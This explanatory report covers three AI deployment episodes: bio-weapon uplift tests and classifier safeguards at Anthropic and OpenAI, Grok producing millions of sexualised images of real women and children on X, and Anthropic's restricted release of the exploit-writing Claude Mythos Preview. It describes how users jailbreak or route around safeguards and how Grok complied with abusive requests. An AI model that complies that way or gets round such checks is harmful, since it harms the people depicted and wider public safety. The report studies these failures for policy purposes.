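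A biological weapon is one of the few ways a small group could kill a very large number of people. Most people who might want one lack the knowledge and skill to make it, and a chatbot might supply some of what they need. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Amodei, who trained as a biologist, calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defence. The article also describes a 2023 demonstration in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT how to assemble a deadly pathogen, put the unassembled parts in a box, and had a colleague take the box to a meeting at the White House. But Esvelt could tell which of ChatGPT's answers were right, so the demonstration did not show that a novice could have done the same.

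### Unable to rule it out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own required protections. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than earlier Claude models on related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 protections, which it might drop if later tests cleared the model. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them.

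OpenAI's equivalent is the High level described in the last section. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. But earlier OpenAI models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI thought that several improvements that each looked minor could together bring a model to it. It therefore rated ChatGPT Agent High as a precaution, and did the same for GPT-5 in August 2025.

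Both companies thus reversed the usual burden of proof: they would have needed evidence of safety to leave the protections off. This is reasonable when tests are imprecise, because a missed danger could kill people, while a false alarm inconveniences some biologists. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Anthropic also avoided the shifting-baseline problem by measuring the help a model gives against the tools available in 2023.

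### The safeguards

Anthropic put classifiers on Opus 4 to block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. It did not design them to stop people from finding single, widely available facts. The experts it consulted thought an attacker would mostly need help with long processes and would have to come back to the model repeatedly. OpenAI's experts likewise expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning.

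This gives the defender an advantage. Suppose a project needs 20 dangerous answers and each request has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the safeguards. If the chances are independent, an attacker would need about 200 requests. The company would block about 180 of them, which would give it many opportunities to notice and ban the account. With a universal jailbreak, the chances are not independent, because a trick that works once will probably work every time. Both companies therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks and offered outside researchers rewards for reporting them. Anthropic said that testers had found a small number of potentially effective ones, and that it had ways to fix them.

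OpenAI monitored ChatGPT Agent with two layers. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the user could safely see the answer. OpenAI needed these layers because, when biologists tried to extract dangerous information, the model's training alone produced a safe response only 88 percent of the time.

Both companies also reviewed conversations afterwards, planned to exempt vetted researchers from some of the blocking, and tightened security around the model weights.

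### Why they did not withhold the models

Both companies' safety frameworks let them release a dangerous model if they judge that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Anthropic also wanted to avoid blanket restrictions, because much of the knowledge that could help a weapon-maker also helps people develop vaccines and treatments. In a later account of the decision, it mentioned scientists who use Claude to organise data and speed up analysis. It also wanted practice with the protections, since it expected the first version to have faults and preferred to find them before the protections were definitely needed. This is the argument for iterative deployment, applied to safeguards. It is a good argument if the model turns out to be below the threshold, but if Opus 4 had been able to make novices dangerous, the faults would have put the public at risk while Anthropic learned from them.

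Commercial pressure probably mattered too. Fortune (2025) noted that ChatGPT Agent came out amid growing competition to build AI agents.

### Written plans and expert questions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Every participant made critical errors.

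Anthropic expressed the result for Opus 4 as an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided that anything up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 therefore passed, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out danger. That was sensible with such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have been over the limit. The upper threshold was less useful, because with a control score of 25 percent even perfect plans would have been an uplift of only 4. (Anthropic had set an alternative threshold in raw scores.)

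The question tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than each of two older Claude models. On a virology test, Anthropic's previous model had already beaten the experts' average of 22 percent. Anthropic was more worried by the results of two long tasks that combined design work with laboratory planning. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one, just above the level at which Anthropic would consider the model dangerous, and 0.72 on the other, which was inconclusive.

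OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent were similarly hard to interpret. The model beat most PhD-level experts on multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how. But it did worse than the median of 19 PhD scientists when it had to find the mistakes in laboratory procedures and explain the fix in its own words. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because these people already had laboratory experience and judgement. It still made errors of detail that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

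### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 76 of them the internet and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and was consulted on the design, but had no authority over it.)

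Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2 percent). Uplift, as defined in the first section, was therefore slightly below zero, but the difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, and was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

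The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little without transforming what they could do.

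Models that beat experts on written tests gave novices little help in the laboratory, because the tests didn't measure how well a novice could use them. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Errors also do more damage in a laboratory than in an exam, since one wrong answer can ruin a week's work. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones, partly because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

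Manual skill is also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, or learn to use the models better.

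### Trained users and newer models

Studies with newer models have mostly found larger effects, though on tasks done on paper or on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on eight sets of biology problems. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. However, the models did better alone than with the novices, which supports the idea that untrained people often fail to use them to their full ability.

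In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled the scores of people with PhDs on a written virology task. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with AI scored 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of trained people, the group OpenAI's experts expected to benefit most.

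Models may also become more dangerous when combined with other software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent and a specialised biological design tool may together have abilities that testing either one alone would not reveal. By September 2026 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models could help sophisticated users with dangerous research, and it had made Claude Fable 5 block a much broader range of biology questions.

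### Known cases

As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have used an AI model in a successful biological attack. The closest known case is an alleged plot in India. Inc. reports that in 2025 the authorities arrested a doctor and accused him of planning to attack crowded places with a plant toxin. Citing The Indian Express, it says officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. That does not show that ChatGPT made him more capable of an attack, since a doctor could probably have found the same information elsewhere. A toxin also can't spread from person to person, so the alleged plot was far from the kind of catastrophe that most worries the companies.

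In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, since summer 2025, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. According to The Decoder, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that such questions surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot that summer. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It also lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025.

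If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI's safeguards did not work as promised. The company had said that users could not cause severe harm with ChatGPT Agent in the ways it had foreseen, and that it might notify the police in extreme cases. Still, Hong and colleagues' results suggest that few novices could turn a written guide into a weapon.

Anthropic published five cases of its own that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All five involved working scientists, some with links to military or other state institutions, who had got around the company's ban on users in their countries. Some were studying changes that could make viruses more dangerous, and others were designing toxins. All of this work could also have had medical uses, and Anthropic did not claim that anyone intended harm.

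The safeguards partly worked in these cases. One researcher planned experiments on a dangerous flu virus, but the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company says gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a platform that resold access to Claude began using a competitor's more permissive model to answer the questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, but the operator returned within days. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on viruses' defences against the immune system. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

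Anthropic had designed its safeguards to stop novices making known weapons, but these users were professionals doing new research. The company concluded that classifiers cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, also called for restricting these abilities to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

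### Eighteen months without an attack

By December 2026 Opus 4 had been out for about eighteen months. If attacks happen at random at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−1.5/T), where T is the average number of years between attacks.

| Average time between attacks | Chance of none in 18 months |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 93% |
| 10 years | 86% |
| 5 years | 74% |
| 2 years | 47% |
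| 6 months | 5% |

Suppose that without AI there would be one major biological attack every 20 years on average, and that AI has doubled the rate. The chance of eighteen months without an attack falls only from 93 to 86 percent, so the absence of an attack in that time is almost no evidence against the doubling. If each attack killed a million people, the doubling would still cause an average of 50,000 more deaths a year.

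Sceptics can reply that the absence of attacks is evidence against the more dramatic claims. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people have seriously tried to make a weapon with a chatbot's help, which nobody knows. If each had a one percent chance of carrying out an attack, the chance that all of them would fail is about 5 percent for 300 people and about 90 percent for ten. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about such weapons, but many of them were probably curious or testing its limits.

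The safeguards may also have prevented attacks, but they are unlikely to fully explain the lack of known attacks in 2025. Nearly all of Active Site's volunteers failed, even with no classifiers blocking them. Anyone could also have used gpt-oss or DeepSeek R1 with the refusals removed. These arguments are much weaker for trained scientists and for the models of 2026. Someone who began preparing an attack with a 2025 model also might not have finished yet.

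## Grok, 2025–2026: sexual images of real people

Grok is the frontier chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI connected it to an image generator and built it into X, Musk's social network. Around New Year 2026, X users had Grok turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures, which Grok's account posted publicly. Evidence of harm appeared within days, whereas such evidence is scarce for biological weapons.

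### How the images spread

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that let users generate adult content, including full nudity. On X, anyone could address Grok in a public reply, and during December more and more users asked it to undress people in photographs. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that Grok's account posted a machine-written apology on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the next day X gave users a new feature for altering real photos.

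Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

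Users could get sexual images without a jailbreak by typing requests such as "put her in a bikini", usually under someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes teenagers who posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a picture of them as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual requests about the same photo, and Grok complied.

X restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation to paying subscribers. Paying users are easier to trace, but they could still make the same pictures. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis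 but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website, where people were making far more explicit material. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on the website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

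### How many images

Three groups took samples of Grok's public output.

| Who | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | A Google AI model, with some checks by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 30 images showed apparent minors in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with some checks by hand | At least 41% showed sexualised women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images |
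| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit | 20,000 random images, 29 December to about 8 January | An AI tool | About 65% were sexualised, or 3 million of 4.6 million; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 of the total |

CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly, to include any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many of the estimated 3 million images were edits of real photographs, or whether the people in them had agreed. A smaller study gives some evidence on this. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian.

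The figure of 23,000 images of children rests on the 101 in CCDH's sample. Chance alone in drawing the sample gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The larger uncertainty is in judging age from a picture. Bouchaud found only 30 such images in a sample of the same size, a rate that would mean about 7,000 if it held for all 4.6 million. But Bouchaud's sample ended just as the flood began and was not designed to be representative, so CCDH's estimate is probably the better one for the whole period. (Bouchaud also reported that 2 percent of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but most of them were not in minimal attire.)

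Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and Musk's side appealed. However, the Times independently estimated a total in the millions, which it called conservative.

For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were generally more explicit than a bikini picture, so the comparison is more useful for judging the scale of the Grok episode than the harm to each victim.

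### xAI's case for fewer restrictions

Musk's main defence was that users are responsible for what they make. On 3 January he wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms of service also hold users responsible for Grok's output. In July 2026 the company sued a 67-year-old man, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children (24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026)). Musk also said that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.

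These remarks have a reasonable basis. People do not usually blame the maker of a photo editor for what its customers do with it. A strict filter blocks lawful requests, such as editing one's own holiday photo or making fun of a billionaire. Nudifying tools already existed, so some abusers would have used those if Grok had refused.

But xAI, unlike the maker of a photo editor, could have checked each image before it was published. Its computers produced every image and Grok's account posted it, often where the victim could see it. Punishing users afterwards also works poorly at this scale. Bouchaud's 20,000 images alone came from 8,500 users, far more than any company is likely to sue. Removal was slow too. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X.

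The censorship argument is stronger against some proposed remedies than against filters. The British government threatened to ban X altogether, which would have cut off a great deal of lawful speech. A rule against undressing real people in images restricts very little speech, and X adopted one itself within about two weeks.

Musk also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement is compatible with the estimates above, which include images of children in swimwear. However, according to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, reported that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

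The existence of other tools reduces the uplift Grok gave a determined abuser. It matters less for the much larger number of people who would never have looked for a nudifying website but were already on X and saw others making these images. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the Times that earlier tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Most of the uplift probably came from putting the tool inside a social network, making it free, and publishing the results automatically.

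### A predictable and preventable harm

xAI could hardly have been surprised. It had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which lists child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images among the risks that developers should identify. X, as a very large platform, also has to assess its risks every year under the EU's Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of its three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

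The remedies were also familiar. A developer can block requests to undress people, refuse to edit photos of children, and check each picture with a classifier before anyone sees it. AI Forensics found that after X began to intervene, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. Part of the fall may have come from limiting the feature to subscribers, which changed who was using it. Still, if X had started with equally effective protections, it might have prevented around four-fifths of the sexualised images.

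xAI seems to have had few people working on this. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

The episode is therefore a poor example of iterative deployment, even though the harm came to light quickly and the company responded. OpenAI could say that its tests had missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because it showed up in long conversations and was hard to measure. A tester could have found Grok's fault in a minute by typing the same request that thousands of users typed. xAI learned almost nothing from the public release that it could not have learned privately, and the release harmed the people in the photographs.

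### Hosted services and downloadable models

Offenders also make abuse images with downloaded models, which no company monitors, so the statistics are hard to interpret. In the United States, companies report suspected abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI sent it tens of thousands of reports, but two American states allege that these were incomplete and that the centre could not act in 90 percent of the cases (Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026)). People who run their own models send no reports, so investigators learn of those images only if someone shares them or the police seize a computer. A rising number of reports could mean that hosted services are producing more abuse images or that companies are detecting more of them, but it is weak evidence about downloaded models.

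Even on X, the problem is wider than Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes a post inviting users to see a neighbour "without clothes", and says X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into such material.

### Investigations, lawsuits and a new ban

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest and had blocked Grok by 12 January. India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review Grok's technology, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. In the United States, 28 advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to drop Grok from their app stores, but Engadget reported later that month that neither had done so.

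European authorities opened investigations, and by early December 2026 those in Britain, France and the EU had not led to a penalty over the images. (The EU did fine X €120 million in late 2025, but for earlier breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks, as Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report.)

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January and can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom limited power over images that people create with a standalone chatbot, so it could examine Grok on X but not the app that made the most explicit material. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content and complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law.

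On 26 January, the EU began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. The Commission said at the start that these risks "seem to have materialised" (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The case was still open in December.

In France, police searched X's Paris office in February, and Musk did not appear for questioning in April. Investigating judges took over the case in May, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The case also covers other matters, including alleged manipulation of X's algorithms.

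On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. The states allege, but have not yet proved, that the companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product. Le Fil IA reports that the complaints quote safety instructions telling Grok to "assume good faith" and not to take "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a minor. If the quotations are accurate, they are strong evidence that some of the failures came from choices about how strict to make the safeguards.

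The British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, which had made sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). According to Clubic, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing before its stock market listing.

An EU ban on nudifying AI took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that developers must also build in adequate safeguards before offering a system in the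 EU.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has yet to enforce the old ones against X. However, AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps. The new ban applies to AI systems wherever people use them. The ban may still miss much of what happened on X, because a picture of a woman in a bikini does not clearly show "intimate parts". Enforcement will also be difficult. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular nudifying websites were still accessible in the EU.

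## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: kept from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a model as capable. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on sale.

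### What the tests found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched for zero-days. They put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file. A copy would read the code, guess where it might fail, run the program to check, and write a report with a demonstration of the flaw. Another copy then discarded the trivial reports.

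Within weeks the researchers had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

Anthropic was more worried by the model's skill at writing exploits, which are working attacks built on a flaw. Its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these exploits would not have worked on an ordinary user's browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning, which suggests that it greatly helps non-specialists. *Measuring LLMs’ ability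 to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as a main reason for limiting access.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which other developers were also pursuing.

### Who got access

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. They were joined by more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), members would use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic would pay for up to $100 million of use, then charge $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source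 security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, but the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. Anthropic denied the shortage, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). A shortage would give a company a reason to limit access that had nothing to do with safety.

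On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these new members, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools, and that no developer known to Anthropic had safeguards good enough for a general release. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, open to any security team that qualifies.

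### How a head start works

Defenders have to fix every flaw that attackers might find, because attackers need only one that works. But defenders can search their own code first, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and detect crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models once developers use them to remove flaws before software ships. Until then, attackers could gain the advantage if laboratories release models carelessly, because old software is full of flaws.

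The comparison is imperfect because a skilled person has to turn a crash found by a fuzzer into an attack, while Mythos Preview can both find the crash and develop the attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how a head start can help defenders. Suppose some widely used programs contain 1,000 serious flaws. Defenders with the model find them all almost at once but can fix only 100 a month. Each month that a flaw stays unfixed after attackers get a similar model counts as one "flaw-month" of exposure.

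| Head start | Flaws fixed per month | Flaws left when attackers catch up | Total exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 months | 100 | 700 | 2,450 |
| 6 months | 100 | 400 | 800 |
| 3 months | 200 | 400 | 400 |

A six-month head start is too short to finish the repairs, but it removes 84 percent of the exposure because the flaws that remain when attackers catch up are also fixed sooner. Doubling the speed of repair helps more than doubling the head start, and finding the flaws faster would not help.

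The example leaves out the danger after a fix is published, when attackers can work backwards from it, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Given only a flaw's catalogue number and the code of its fix, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that took full control of a Linux machine. This took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Users who are slow to install updates may therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

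A head start also ends when rivals catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI already had one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models about equally capable. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out on 13 May that anyone could already use OpenAI's model. So Glasswing's members led the general public by about five weeks at most. Their lead over criminals was probably longer, since GPT-5.5 had safeguards. By October, though, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and remove any safeguards it had.

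### Found, confirmed and fixed

In the first weeks, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May. The company did not say how many of these the partners had fixed, but it gave more detail about its own search of open-source software. Anthropic's public dashboard has later figures, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

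| Open-source flaws | Rated high or critical by the model, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 | 629 |

(The 530 reports and 75 fixes in May also include some flaws whose severity people had reassessed. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request, so these may include false alarms.)

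About one in seven reports had led to a fix by May, and about one in eight by November, so fixes were not catching up with reports. No one had yet checked most of the candidates. Some maintainers, already swamped by poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that own their code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The monthly record was about 490 before the April announcement, and the total rose to about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Some of the increase may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws, with or without Mythos Preview.

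The model also seems to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined five reported flaws and confirmed one. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when its detailed list showed 202.

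### Governments, banks and a leak

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks on the day of the announcement. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks were preparing for Mythos Preview and models like it. Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Australia's central bank was also assessing the risk to the financial system. The White House wanted more access for itself, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), but it soon opposed giving more companies access.

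Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced, despite the limits on access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and The Next Web reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's usual naming pattern. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

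The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and there is no public sign that anyone copied the weights. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic's monitoring had apparently failed to stop it for two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the industry, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He also assumed that China had already gained access, though he gave no evidence beyond the ease of the first breach. Expanding Glasswing protected more software but also gave more people a chance to leak or misuse the model.

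### Was the alarm overstated?

Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". His company, OpenAI, had a rival product and was taking a similar approach. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was preparing a comparable model for a small set of companies. In May, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

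The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had no such stake, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and said it was untrue that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did. He also complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He had earlier pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user.

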